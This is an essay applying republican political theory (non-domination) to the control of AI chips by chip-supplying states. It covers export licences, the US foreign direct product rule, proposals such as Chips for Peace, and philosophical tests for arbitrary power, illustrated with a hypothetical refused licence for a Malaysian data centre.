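# Non-domination and AI compute oversight by chip-supplying states

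## Who controls AI chips, and what domination means

Compute oversight is the use of control over AI chips to monitor, limit or set conditions on how people develop and use artificial intelligence. "Compute" means computing power, which developers of advanced AI get from specialised chips. A few companies in a few countries design and manufacture these chips, and the governments of those countries can decide who receives them. The United States already does this through export controls, which it justifies by its own national security and foreign policy. Some writers have proposed using the same control for the broader purpose of preventing AI disasters wherever they might start and spreading AI's benefits.

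Republican political theory, which is unrelated to the US party, gives a reason to object to such a scheme even if it works as intended. The theory descends from a Roman idea of freedom as the status of having no master. Its central concept is domination. People are dominated when someone else has a power to interfere in their choices that they cannot check, even if that power is never used. A government that controlled the world's supply of AI chips could therefore dominate the people who depend on it while treating them well.

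### Why chips are a point of control

An AI model comes from data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the easiest of these for a government to control (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Anyone can easily copy a published dataset or algorithm, and the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object. While one developer is using its full capacity, nobody else can use it, and whoever has it in their building can shut other users out, most crudely by unplugging it.

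Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Training and running an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of them, along with cooling, networking and a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. There are surely more now, but a data centre of that size is still hard to conceal because it draws as much power as a town.

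Regulators can count chips, too, and measure how fast each one works. US rules measure speed by total processing performance, or TPP. Even outsiders can make a rough count of the world's AI chips, though no comparable count is possible for the talent of AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage to estimate that the AI chips sold worldwide in recent years add up to more than 15 million H100 equivalents. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the standard unit, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.) Together those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City.

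### Who makes them

All this matters more because very few countries make AI chips, and at some steps of production a single company has most or all of the market.

The leading designer of AI chips is Nvidia, an American company. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a sponsored chart, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the chart's total. Three other American companies followed: Google with 976,000, AMD with 226,000 and Amazon with 221,000. Huawei, the one Chinese firm among the leaders, shipped 132,000, which leaves the four American designers with about 97% of the total. Older sources often put Nvidia's share above 90% because they count only graphics processors in data centres, which leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

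Nvidia owns no factory that could produce these designs, so it sends them to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' specifications. The dominant foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* puts TSMC at 75% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung of South Korea at 6% and SMIC of China at 5%. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC at 72.5% for the previous quarter. Both figures cover all foundry-made chips, including cheap ones for screens and power supplies, so they probably understate TSMC's share of advanced AI chips, which *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) put at 90%.

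TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. As of February 2026, ASML, in the Netherlands, was the only company that made EUV machines, although American and Chinese competitors had begun to emerge (Lahiri, 2026, *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind*). ASML's researchers had just found a way to strengthen the light source, which could raise chip output by as much as half by the end of the decade. EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some engineers think older methods could also print high-end chips, but considerably less efficiently.

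An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it working. In the second quarter of 2026, two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, held 50% and 33% of this market, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Micron, an American company, had nearly all the rest. The Chinese firm CXMT had reached 10% of the market for ordinary working memory by then, but does not appear in the high-bandwidth figures.

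The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are supplier states, meaning that each has legal power over a part of the supply chain that others cannot soon replace. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom hold important patents or make important inputs such as wafers. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the chain's value.

Most of the finished chips then go to a handful of American buyers. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Many users therefore rent chips over the internet instead of buying them. As customers of a cloud company, they depend on American law even when no chip crosses a border.

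*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, gives several reasons to doubt how much power supplying states gain from controlling chips. Smugglers reportedly move chips to China through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Developers keep getting more out of the hardware they have, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built competitive models despite US controls. A country can also gain a good deal by using smaller models widely, which doesn't require frontier hardware.

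These are good reasons to think that chip controls will not stop a large and determined rival. They apply less to a hospital network in Ghana or a start-up in Chile, which has neither a smuggling operation nor a domestic chip industry. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies. Supplier states may have real power over an importing party (a state, firm or institution outside the supplier states that depends on their chips) even if China can work around the controls.

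### Export licences and the foreign direct product rule

Chip-supplying states use export licences to control sales to particular buyers. An export licence is a government's permission to send a specified item to a specified recipient, usually for a stated use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses chip exports. An exporter must work out how the regulations classify the chip, largely from its technical performance, and then consider where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Some combinations need no licence. For the others, the exporter applies to BIS, which can approve the sale, refuse it or approve it with conditions.

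The conditions on a licence matter most for oversight. Refusing a licence only keeps chips from a buyer, while a conditional licence can require the buyer to report how it uses them, guard the building that houses them in a certain way, or promise not to pass them on. The buyer has to keep complying if it wants the next shipment.

The AI Diffusion Rule, though never enforced, remains the clearest example of one government ranking nearly every other by how much computing power it may have. The Biden administration issued the rule in its last days, in January 2025. It covered the most powerful AI chips and the storage of advanced model weights, the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule divided the world into three groups, with almost no restrictions for a small set of close American allies and much heavier ones elsewhere.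 As Chatham House notes, the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. It had been due to take effect that month.

An ordinary export licence applies to goods that leave the country issuing it. TSMC's chips leave from Taiwan, but US law governs their export as well as Taiwanese law. The US foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods that other countries make with American technology or tools.

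Suppose a company in Asia designs an AI processor, orders it from TSMC and wants it delivered to a data centre in a third country. No American takes part. Three facts decide whether the delivery needs a licence from Washington:

- what the product is, which for AI chips means whether it exceeds certain performance thresholds;
- what went into making it, including the equipment in the factory as well as any technology in the chip itself;
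- where it is going, or who will use it.

The middle condition is easy to meet because advanced chip factories everywhere rely on American equipment. If the chip is powerful enough and the destination is restricted, the Taiwanese manufacturer needs permission from BIS to deliver it, even if the chip has never entered the United States.

The rule dates from 1959 and caused little controversy for some sixty years, since officials applied it to military goods and satellites. In 2020 the first Trump administration added a version for certain companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence that BIS often refuses. This version drops the condition about the product. The US government took action against Seagate, a disk-drive maker with its legal home in Ireland, for selling hard disks to Huawei, which is on the list. The disks were ordinary commercial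 goods, but Seagate had coated them using machines that were a product of controlled American technology, which it had lawfully sent to its factories in Singapore.

The other supplier states have their own export laws, and several coordinate them with the United States. The foreign direct product rule also lets American officials apply US export controls directly to factories in those states. Another US rule, effective 19 November 2026, deals with remote access to advanced chips.

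### What benevolent oversight would look like

Here, oversight counts as benevolent if its purpose is to serve everyone it affects, including the people whose access to chips it restricts. The stated purposes of existing US controls are American security and foreign policy, so examples of benevolent oversight come mainly from proposals.

*Chips for Peace* is an early and unusually complete proposal for AI oversight by chip-supplying states. Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, took the name from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech and much of the structure from the nuclear treaties. Member states would make three commitments. They would regulate their own frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) to prevent catastrophes. They would share the benefits, above all with poorer countries, through measures such as subsidised access to models, dedicated computing capacity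 or cash. And they would work together to keep high-risk systems out of the hands of non-members, through export controls among other means. The scheme would not cover models without dangerous capabilities. O'Keefe acknowledges that the agreement depends on the ability of the United States and its allies to cut off the supply of AI chips to states that do not comply, much as control of highly enriched uranium supports the regulation of nuclear energy.

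O'Keefe proposes that member states negotiate common standards, which an intergovernmental organisation would issue and each member would write into its own law. He does not think that states would trust an international regulator to govern their AI industries directly, at least for now. Inspectors from the organisation and reviewers from other member states would check compliance. The most influential members would also check it through intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy. A state that failed to comply would risk expulsion, and with it the loss of frontier hardware and software.

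He recognizes that this leaves the strongest members very powerful. He writes that the allies may want procedures that "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", and that the states due to receive benefits should take the lead in saying which ones they want. But he leaves the procedures for the future and does not settle who would rule on an expulsion. Non-members would have access to high-risk models only on the members' conditions.

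Chatham House's comment of April 2026 proposes a newer design with a narrower purpose. Because controls on chips alone can be evaded, it would add limits on the compute available for training powerful models, checks on who can reach frontier systems through the cloud, and restrictions on what queries people may run on a finished model and at what scale. "The US and its partners" would make these decisions through a shared system, to prevent gaps between countries' rules. The targets are American adversaries, so this oversight is only partly benevolent. Control over queries would also reach much further into users' daily work than control over shipments does. The comment also warns middle powers against relying on technology they do not control, and prefers an arrangement in which no single actor controls every layer. This is close to a republican concern, though the comment bases it on security.

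Other advice leaves the decisions to the US government alone. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended that it enforce its chip controls more strictly while helping other countries get useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier computing capacity of their own. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would get data centres, with safeguards to prevent them from overtaking the United States. Recipients might well gain from such offers, but they would also become more dependent on the United States.

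Sastry and colleagues describe many of the mechanisms that any of these schemes could use, including an international registry of chips, reports from cloud companies on large training runs, and hardware for enforcing rules on chips remotely. They take no position on who should enforce those rules. They use "policymaker" to mean any "(ideally legitimate)" authority, from a national government to an AI company or an international coalition. They count the concentration of power among the risks of the whole approach and call for procedural safeguards on every control.

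### The kindly master

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025), an article on AI and republican freedom, uses a version of an old example to separate two ideas that people usually treat as one when they talk about freedom. In the example, a slave has a kind master who gives no orders, inflicts no punishments, and lets him spend each day as he likes. The master could end this treatment at any moment, for any reason, and nobody could hold him to account.

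One idea of freedom is non-interference. Isaiah Berlin gave its best-known modern statement, calling it negative liberty and defining it as being able to "act unobstructed by others". A slave is free in his daily choices under this definition for as long as he is lucky enough that nobody obstructs him.

The other idea is freedom as non-domination, and on this account he is not free at all. Its main modern sources are the philosopher Philip Pettit, who set out the theory in *Republicanism* (1997), and the historian Quentin Skinner, who followed with *Liberty Before Liberalism* (1998). In a 1996 definition that Hamilton quotes, Pettit says that one person dominates another to the extent that he has the capacity to interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices that the other can make. This differs from Berlin's account because the capacity to interfere is enough, even if it is never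 used. Pettit says that freedom requires both open doors and the absence of a doorkeeper who can shut one at little or no loss to himself.

In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) says that interference includes taking away one of a person's options, attaching a penalty to it, or misleading the person about what the options are, for instance with a bluff. Refusing an export licence would take an option away from a buyer, and threatening to refuse the next one if the buyer trains a certain kind of model would attach a penalty to that choice. On Pettit's definition, an official who can do these things without the buyer's permission or control has a power of arbitrary interference even before anyone applies for a licence.

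An unused power matters partly because people adapt to it. Hamilton mentions a spouse who overpraises a bad-tempered partner to keep the peace. The partner hasn't interfered, but the spouse is constantly trying not to upset them. A government that relied on imported chips might similarly soften its criticism of a supplier state, or drop a plan for its own AI industry, without being threatened.

More fundamentally, Pettit argues that people should be able to count on their freedom even if someone else's mood changes. He applies this to governments as well as to individuals. A people might live securely and well under a benevolent despot or colonial administration, but their rulers would still dominate them, because their good treatment would depend only on the rulers' good will.

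Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, reply that their view can explain most of what is wrong in the slave's position. Because his master can punish him, the slave probably cannot both speak his mind and go unpunished. He therefore has fewer combinations of actions open to him than a free person has, which is a loss of negative liberty. Carter and Kramer disagree with Pettit mainly about a master so reliably kind that he will almost certainly never interfere. They would say that this master's slave has lost very little freedom, whatever else may be wrong with his situation, while Pettit would say that he is still unfree.

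The disagreement may be less pressing for chips than it seems, because no supplier state has been that reliable. Chatham House describes American policy as erratic: one administration tried to restrict chips across most of the world, the next relaxed controls on some advanced Nvidia processors while putting a 25% tariff on them, and Congress meanwhile pushed to tighten the controls again. A buyer who cares only about the probability of interference therefore also has reason to worry. But benevolent oversight is meant to be steadier, and if it were, the two theories would lead to different judgments of it.

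Freedom as non-domination permits some restrictions. In Pettit's example, an alcoholic may thank a friend for locking up the drinks cupboard. The friend's interference protects a choice the alcoholic wants to be able to make, and it does not dominate him if he can have the key back when he asks. By the same reasoning, importing parties could remain free under strict limits on AI chips if they had enough control over those limits. Republican theorists disagree about what such control must consist of.

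## Choosing a test for arbitrary power

Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that republicans object to an arbitrary power of interference, where "arbitrary" describes the power and means roughly "unchecked". In ordinary English, an arbitrary decision is a capricious or unfair one. Pettit's earlier phrase, "a power of arbitrary interference", would suggest that the interference itself is bad. An official might refuse a chip licence for excellent reasons and still have arbitrary power, because nobody could have stopped her from refusing it for terrible ones.

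Defining a check is harder. Republican theorists have proposed at least three definitions, and a system of compute oversight could meet one and fail another.

### How one party controls another

In his 2010 work on international order, Pettit began with control in general and then asked which kinds threaten freedom. Suppose party A cares what party B does. A has some control over B's choice if A's actions, or just A's presence, make B more likely to choose the way A wants than B would be without A.

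Much control of this kind is harmless. A doctor who explains the risks of smoking makes it more likely that her patient will quit, but the patient can still weigh her reasons and keep smoking. Pettit calls control alien when it removes or replaces B's options and B cannot stop this.

The most obvious form of alien control is interference, such as refusing a licence. Penalties count too, because they replace one option with another. An employee who could once speak out about an election and keep her job may now only be able to speak out and lose it, which is a different option even if she would use the same words.

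A can also control B without interfering. In invigilation, A watches what B does and stands ready to interfere if B makes the wrong choice. Suppose B can do x or y, A prefers x, and B would choose x 70% of the time if left alone. If A can block nine out of ten attempts at y, and B then falls back on x, the probability that B does x rises from 0.7 to 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.9), or 0.97. In 70 cases out of 100, A does nothing because B chooses x anyway.

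Pettit thinks that B has lost something even in those 70 cases. Before A came along, B could do x. Now B can only do x-provided-A-allows-it, and the same goes for y. A has replaced both options without acting. A data centre with a renewable chip licence might want to rent some of its computing time to a foreign university. If BIS can end the licence whenever it dislikes a customer, the data centre's real option is to rent to the university provided BIS allows it, even if BIS has no objection to the university and never contacts the data centre.

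Inhibition is another form of alien control, and it works through B's beliefs. B expects A to interfere and gives up on y in advance, so A does not have to interfere. This can work even if A is bluffing. Pettit quotes Thomas Hobbes on this point: "reputation of power is power".

Pettit also requires A to know about the power. A government that did not know how much of the world's chip supply its laws could stop could interfere with foreign buyers, but it would not yet dominate them. Any government that runs a licensing system for chips knows it has this power.

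Control that is not alien comes in two kinds. One kind, like a doctor's advice, gives the other party reasons that it can take or leave. If BIS officials show a foreign company evidence that thieves could easily get into its building, and the company buys better locks, the officials have not dominated the company. But if they hint that the next licence depends on the locks, their advice becomes a threat.

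The other kind is interference that B can check. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) gives a precise version of the drinks-cupboard example. I hand you the key and make you promise to return it no sooner than 24 hours after I ask. When you make me wait, you interfere with my choice, but on my terms. If you made me wait 24 hours because I had annoyed you, or because you had decided on your own that it would do me good, you would dominate me. The cupboard stays shut for 24 hours in each case, so the difference must lie in who controls the key.

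### Interests, control and rules

Pettit's test in *Republicanism* (1997) was whether something forces the people in power to track the interests and opinions of those they interfere with. Only shared interests count. A thief has an interest in escaping punishment, but he also shares everyone's interest in having a criminal law, so a state that is forced to serve that shared interest does not dominate him by punishing him. A restriction on chips could likewise pass the test even if every buyer wanted an exemption, so long as the buyers shared an interest in preventing AI disasters and something forced the supplier state to act on it.

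The supplier state must be under pressure to serve that interest. If it does so only by choice, like the benevolent colonial rulers in Pettit's example, nothing makes it continue. Pettit accepts only checks from outside the power-holder's will. This excludes officials' consciences, because someone may sincerely believe that interference is wrong and still interfere out of weakness or malice. A supplier state could decide every licence application in the buyers' interests for ten years and still fail the 1997 test, if it would have faced no consequences for stopping.

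By *On the People's Terms* (2012), Simpson notes, Pettit had replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled" as the mark of dominating interference, and the people affected had to do the controlling. Dzoba, in *Guarding Against Imperium*, traces the related idea of "counter control" to Pettit's attempts to answer liberal critics and to explain how interference can fail to dominate without first deciding whether it is morally right. The change matters for benevolent oversight. A foreign court that was legally required to serve your interests, and did so faithfully without consulting you, could pass the 1997 test. You would be like a child with a well-supervised guardian. Under the 2012 test you would be unfree, because you would have no control over the court.

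When many people live under one government, no one person can set its terms. Pettit therefore asks that each citizen have an equal share of influence over what the government does. Demanding more would mean demanding power over one's fellow citizens. The influence must also not depend on the government's permission, so the people need to be ready to resist through protest, civil disobedience and, as a last resort, revolution if the government stops listening. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit argues that, of the approaches he considers, only this one keeps individuals from being dominated. He rejects theories that base a state's legitimacy on its benefits or merits.

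Simpson doubts that a tiny share of influence amounts to control, and doesn't see how making the shares equal helps. When a gang attacks one of its members, he doesn't control the attack, even if he has always had as much say as anyone else. The philosopher Niko Kolodny similarly objects that the state would stop being an alien power only if you somehow gave its commands to yourself. Pettit answers that this isn't necessary. He requires that citizens together constrain what the state does and, separately, that the way they do so protects each of them against the state's power. The gang member has a vote, but he seems to lack this protection.

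The political theorist Frank Lovett proposes a test that does not require popular control. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), he defines power as arbitrary to the extent that it is not constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. Rules that officials can ignore do not count as effective. This test is the easiest to apply, since one can read the rules and check whether anybody enforces them. It also reflects people's wish to know where they stand under the law and plan accordingly.

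But a known and well-enforced rule can still be bad, or written for you by other people. *Freedom in the well ordered republic* (2025) makes a related criticism of Lovett's wider theory, that it concentrates too much on whether particular choices are free and too little on whether people have the standing of free persons in relation to their government.

*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) describes the disagreement behind these tests. Some republicans think the person affected must exercise the control, directly or indirectly, while others would accept control by that person's allies or by well-designed legal constraints. But they all want protection that would hold even if the weaker party wanted something different or the stronger party turned hostile.

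### A refused licence in Malaysia

The tests give different results in the following hypothetical case. A Malaysian-owned data centre orders 2,000 H100-class chips to rent to hospitals and universities. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands that developers typically use for an advanced model, but the sale needs an American licence, and BIS refuses to grant one. The officials have no commercial motive. They worry that someone could divert the chips to a dangerous project, and they believe that the refusal makes everyone safer, including Malaysians. In this case, the law leaves the decision to their judgment and gives the company no way to challenge it.

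This arrangement fails every test. Nothing forces the officials to consider Malaysian interests, no Malaysian has any control over them, and no rule limits what they may decide. Their good motives don't change this, and neither would approving the sale, since the company would still have needed their permission to get its chips.

The verdicts differ when someone checks the officials' power in one way but not in others. The table adds three more invented arrangements to the original one.

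| Arrangement | Forced to track Malaysian interests? | Controlled by those affected? | Bound by known rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials use their own judgment | No | No | No |
| Washington publishes a strict limit and American courts enforce it | Not necessarily | No | Yes |
| A tribunal chosen by supplier states must overturn any refusal that harms the shared interests of everyone affected | Yes | No | Probably |
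| A council of states, each with one vote, decides every case as it sees fit | Not necessarily | Partly | No |

Suppose a strict limit allows each data centre in Malaysia at most 1,000 H100-class chips a year, and officials can neither approve 1,001 for a friend nor refuse 900 to a critic. The company is better off because it knows how many chips it can have and has no reason to flatter anyone at BIS. On Lovett's test, the officials no longer dominate it.

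However, Lovett's question also applies to the people who wrote the limit. If they can change it to 100 next year for any reason they like, the company depends on the legislators instead of the officials. Suppose, then, that a constitutional provision fixes the limit permanently. The arrangement now clearly passes Lovett's test but fails Pettit's 2012 test, because foreigners chose the limit and Malaysians cannot change it. A colony with a written constitution drafted in the imperial capital would be in much the same position. The 1997 test gives no fixed answer. Whoever wrote the limit might have had to consider Malaysian interests, but a rule can bind officials tightly to something that does Malaysians no good.

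Like the well-supervised guardian, the tribunal passes the 1997 test because it must overturn refusals that harm shared interests, but fails the 2012 test because Malaysians have no say in who sits on it or how it understands those interests. It probably passes Lovett's test, which allows commonly known goals to count as constraints, unless "shared interests" is so vague that the judges can decide as they please.

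By contrast, the council gives Malaysia some control through its vote, but a majority could still sacrifice the company to please a powerful member. That would put the company in the gang member's position. The company could not even predict the result, because the council would have no rules to go by.

Some refusals may be too minor to matter. Pettit thinks that domination is clearly objectionable only when it affects a person's basic liberties, the choices that people in a given society need to flourish. These liberties vary with technology, and his examples include access to material resources and making contracts. On this view, a hospital that could not get computing time to read its scans would have a better claim than a company that wanted a larger profit. It is a further question whether the company or the Malaysian state can itself be dominated, or only the people in it.

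### Whether unused power matters

Matthew Kramer, who defends freedom as non-interference, imagines a giant who is far stronger and cleverer than anyone in the nearby community. He could make himself its ruler, but he hates the idea and goes to live alone in a cave. A republican seems to have to say that the giant still dominates his neighbours. Kramer thinks they are about as free as they would be without him.

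He and Ian Carter can say this because, as *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* summarizes their view, how free people are now depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with them later. If the giant almost certainly won't interfere, people have lost very little freedom. According to Goldwater, they accept that a slave's exposure to interference is also a matter of likelihood.

Lovett and Pettit reject the common criticism that republicans ignore probability. The probability that A interferes with B is the probability that A will want to interfere multiplied by the probability that A will succeed if A wants to. Lovett and Pettit want social institutions to make the second probability as low as possible, whatever the first is.

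Suppose officials in one country have a 2% chance of wanting to cut off a foreign buyer, and nothing would stop them. Officials in another country have a 50% chance of wanting to cut off their buyer, but courts block 96% of their attempts. The chance of a cut-off is 2% in both countries (0.02 × 1 and 0.5 × 0.04). On this probability alone, Carter and Kramer must rate the two buyers as equally free. A republican would say that the first buyer depends on what the officials want and the second on the courts.

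The giant's neighbours don't seem to have lost much, which counts somewhat against the republicans. Pettit does grant that people should worry more as interference becomes more likely. He holds only that being under someone's power is a second reason to object, and that this reason remains however unlikely interference is.

This second reason is stronger in the chip case than in the giant's. The giant's strength is natural, and his neighbours could hardly weaken him without attacking him. Governments created the licensing power by statute and regulation, so they can put checks on it. American chip policy has also shifted from one administration to the next, whereas the giant keeps the same character for life. Checks that bound every administration would therefore serve a buyer better, even on Carter and Kramer's terms.

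### Whether any group could dominate anyone

If an option changes as soon as someone could block it, then perhaps every option anyone has is really an option to do x provided everyone else allows it. Thomas Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford, bases an objection on this thought. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can interfere with him alone, though any two can together. In one version, the first master wants to interfere and the other two refuse to help. Simpson thinks that both of the kind masters plainly dominate the slave, because the interference would happen if either changed his mind. In another version, all three are kind. Two masters would now have to change their minds, but the slave still does as he likes only because the masters jointly let him, and he would still be wise to stay in their favour.

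A republican could answer that only a single agent can dominate. Kolodny framed a test that fits this answer, which is whether A would succeed in interfering if A alone decided to and everyone else's intentions stayed the same. None of the three kind masters would succeed. But Simpson points out that no citizen would succeed alone against the state either, and republicans need citizens to have power over the state, because otherwise the state dominates them all. Citizens have that power together, just as holidaymakers on a beach can save a drowning swimmer by forming a chain, even before they have linked arms.

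Republicans face a dilemma over whether people who have not yet organised themselves can have a power together. If they can, each of us lives among countless groups with the power to attack us, and nobody is free. If they cannot, citizens do not control their state, and again nobody is free.

Lovett and Pettit reply that being able to form a group does not amount to being able to act as one. They describe a woman who jogs through a park each evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her, and two of them may even wish to. But to act on the wish, each must know that the other shares it, and they need a plan obvious to both, such as where to meet. They have no power over her as a pair until they discover their shared wish, which in a healthy society they probably never will, since asking around for help with an assault is risky.

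By contrast, a group of white racists in a café in the American South of the early twentieth century dominates a Black customer who walks in, even before anyone speaks. Everyone there knows that if one of the group orders the customer out, the others will join in, so the group is already in a position to act. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a capable team. The people of a good democracy can be a capable team against an abusive government, because protesters know that others will back them and civic groups can organise resistance. These habits of support and resistance also make it hard to organise an attack on a random citizen, so the people need not dominate individual citizens.

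The reply is weakest in Simpson's original case, because three masters in one household could easily discover each other's wishes. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave may have good reason to fear them, but say that his reason is the probability that they will form a team, and that he is not yet under a team's power. This keeps the definition intact, but the slave still has to flatter them. According to Pettit, Kolodny objected that ignorance of one another's wishes is hardly an external constraint, and that a hidden power is likely to come to light. Pettit accepts the second point but says that it only makes future domination likely. In another reply to the dilemma, Ingham and Lovett use a game-theoretic model to show how much depends on how hard it is to get people to act together.

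Dorothea Gädeke, another republican, avoids the problem by changing the definition. Icardi (2025) explains in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* that Gädeke counts someone's ability to interfere with you at will as domination only if it rests on a lasting, structural inequality of power. Kolodny (2025) replies in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* that this is no longer a theory of domination. He thinks it confirms that the concept is an "unstable amalgam" of two worries, one about invasion and the other about social hierarchy.

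If Kolodny is right, the Malaysian company's complaint looks weaker. BIS has not taken anything the company owned, and Kolodny thinks that only individual people can stand in relations of inferiority. The company's staff would therefore need to point to particular people who ranked above them. That requirement seems odd, because they are troubled that their work depends on a decision they can't affect, and this would trouble them just as much if an agency with no identifiable head had made it.

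The coalition objection does little to weaken the case against unchecked compute oversight. An agency such as BIS already has the staff, legal powers and procedures to refuse a licence, so the case does not depend on imagining strangers joining forces. The agency's power is also structural in Gädeke's sense, since it rests on a supply chain that others cannot soon replace.

Lovett and Pettit's distinction is still useful for two less obvious powers. The first is the power of supplier states acting together. Governments that already coordinate their export controls know how to reach each other and what a joint restriction would look like, so they may be able to act as a group even in years when they restrict nothing. The second is the power to disable chips remotely after delivery, which Sastry and colleagues discuss among possible enforcement mechanisms. A supplier state that could order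 the necessary hardware but has not done so might come to dominate its customers in this way, but does not yet. Once the hardware is in place and the state can use it at will, the state dominates them even if it never disables a chip.

### A test for compute oversight

Here, a supplier state's power over an importing party counts as suitably checked if it meets these conditions:

- Publicly known rules limit what the supplier state may do, and someone enforces them against it.
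- The importing party can contest a decision in a forum that can change it.
- Importing parties share control over the rules and the forum, so that the supplier state cannot write, rewrite or abolish them alone.

This is Pettit's 2012 test with Lovett's rules built in. The rules matter because a company can't argue that officials have made a mistake if it doesn't know what they were supposed to do. Contestation protects individuals in a way that a vote alone would not. If the test didn't require shared control, the permanent limit of 1,000 chips would pass as long as the company could challenge a miscounted order in court.

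The 1997 test is less useful here, although it comes closest to what benevolent officials hope to achieve. It is harder to apply than a test of who can overturn a decision, because one would first have to settle what the importing parties' shared interests are, including how dangerous 2,000 chips in Malaysia might be, and the parties are likely to disagree about that.

The combined test is strict, and a regime could do a great deal of good while failing it. A regime that fails the test dominates, and whether preventing some harm could justify that domination is a separate question. Domination also comes in degrees. A regime whose only safeguard is enforceable rules dominates less than one with no rules, and a regime without enforceable rules fails by any republican's standard.

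Shared control cannot mean a veto for every buyer, since one buyer could then expose all the others to any risk it liked. Protection doesn't have to be perfect, and Pettit suggests an "eyeball test" for how much is enough: people should be able to look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to the other because of the other's power to interfere. In the case of chips, the Malaysian owner might write a newspaper column against American policy in the week before BIS considers her application. If the possible effect on her licence gives her good reason not to publish it, the checks are too weak.

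## Deciding whose freedom is at stake

When BIS refuses chips to a Malaysian data centre, the company loses hardware, researchers lose computing time they would have rented, and the Malaysian government loses some influence over the country's AI industry. Any of them might complain, so anyone designing a right to object has to decide who holds it. Giving it to the government helps the researchers only if the government represents their interests.

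Republicans start from individual people. Ronzoni (2024), in *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, states the basic entitlement in its widest form, that nobody may dominate anybody else, whichever side of a border either person is on. States matter because people need them for protection. Republicans disagree about how individuals' claims become claims that a state can make, and about which states can make them.

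### From persons to states

Pettit defines a people as the individuals whom a state governs by force of law and in whose name it claims to act. Every state therefore has a people, whether or not its members share a language or culture. He also thinks a state is an agent, because it pursues goals and makes commitments that others can hold it to. If the citizens control their state, its laws and treaties are theirs too, and they act through it much as a client acts through a lawyer.

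Suppose the citizens vote for a public computing centre and their parliament pays for it, but the chips will arrive only if officials in Washington agree. However well these citizens control their government, they control it only within limits that someone else has set. This is why Pettit objects when an outside power dominates such a state. He is concerned with the loss to the people who act through the state, and sees nothing bad in the domination of a corporate body as such.

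In Pettit's account, a people can claim protection only for its "sovereign liberties", the choices that every people could exercise at the same time. Just as a person's basic liberties exclude assault, these exclude attacking other countries, overusing shared resources such as fish stocks, and adding unilaterally to global harms such as climate change or antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Building computing capacity for hospitals would probably count as a sovereign liberty, but training a system that could cause a disaster abroad probably would not, for the same reason that adding to antibiotic resistance does not. Pettit expects states to settle the list together over a long period of debate, so a supplier state could not write it alone.

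### Which states can complain

Pettit gives this protection only to some states. According to Gädeke's reconstruction in *The Domination of States* (2016), Pettit holds that a state has a claim of its own if it can provide basic services and its people control it through elections, contestation and accountability. An undemocratic government that does not oppress its people may also qualify, because it may represent them in a weaker sense. Where any other regime rules, outsiders should concern themselves with the individuals who live there. Pettit thinks it "would be madness" to treat the independence of an oppressive state as an ideal, because doing so could protect a government while it murders its citizens.

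He nevertheless holds that every people, including one under a dictator, has a claim against outside domination. Gädeke asks how the people can have this claim if their state does not. One possible explanation is that the subjects of a dictatorship are only a collection of individuals, with no collective agent for an outsider to dominate. Another is that there is such an agent, but dominating its state may do the individuals more good than harm. Gädeke rejects both explanations, the second because a worthy purpose cannot make arbitrary power less arbitrary.

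Her case against the other explanation begins with Pettit's own work with Christian List on how groups decide. Three ministers, for example, might agree to buy a cluster of chips only if it is both affordable and safe. One thinks it is both, another thinks it is affordable but unsafe, and the third thinks it is safe but unaffordable. Two of the three therefore judge the cluster affordable, two judge it safe, and two oppose buying it. To be consistent, the group must give up one of these majority judgements, and it may end up buying a cluster that most of its members don't want.

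A group that resolves such conflicts has views of its own, though they still depend on what its members think. Someone who dominates the group therefore dominates its members in their ability to decide things together, even if each is secure in private life. Gädeke's examples of these joint decisions, which no member could make alone, are an orchestra's choice to play Mahler's Fifth Symphony and a state's choice to introduce free health care.

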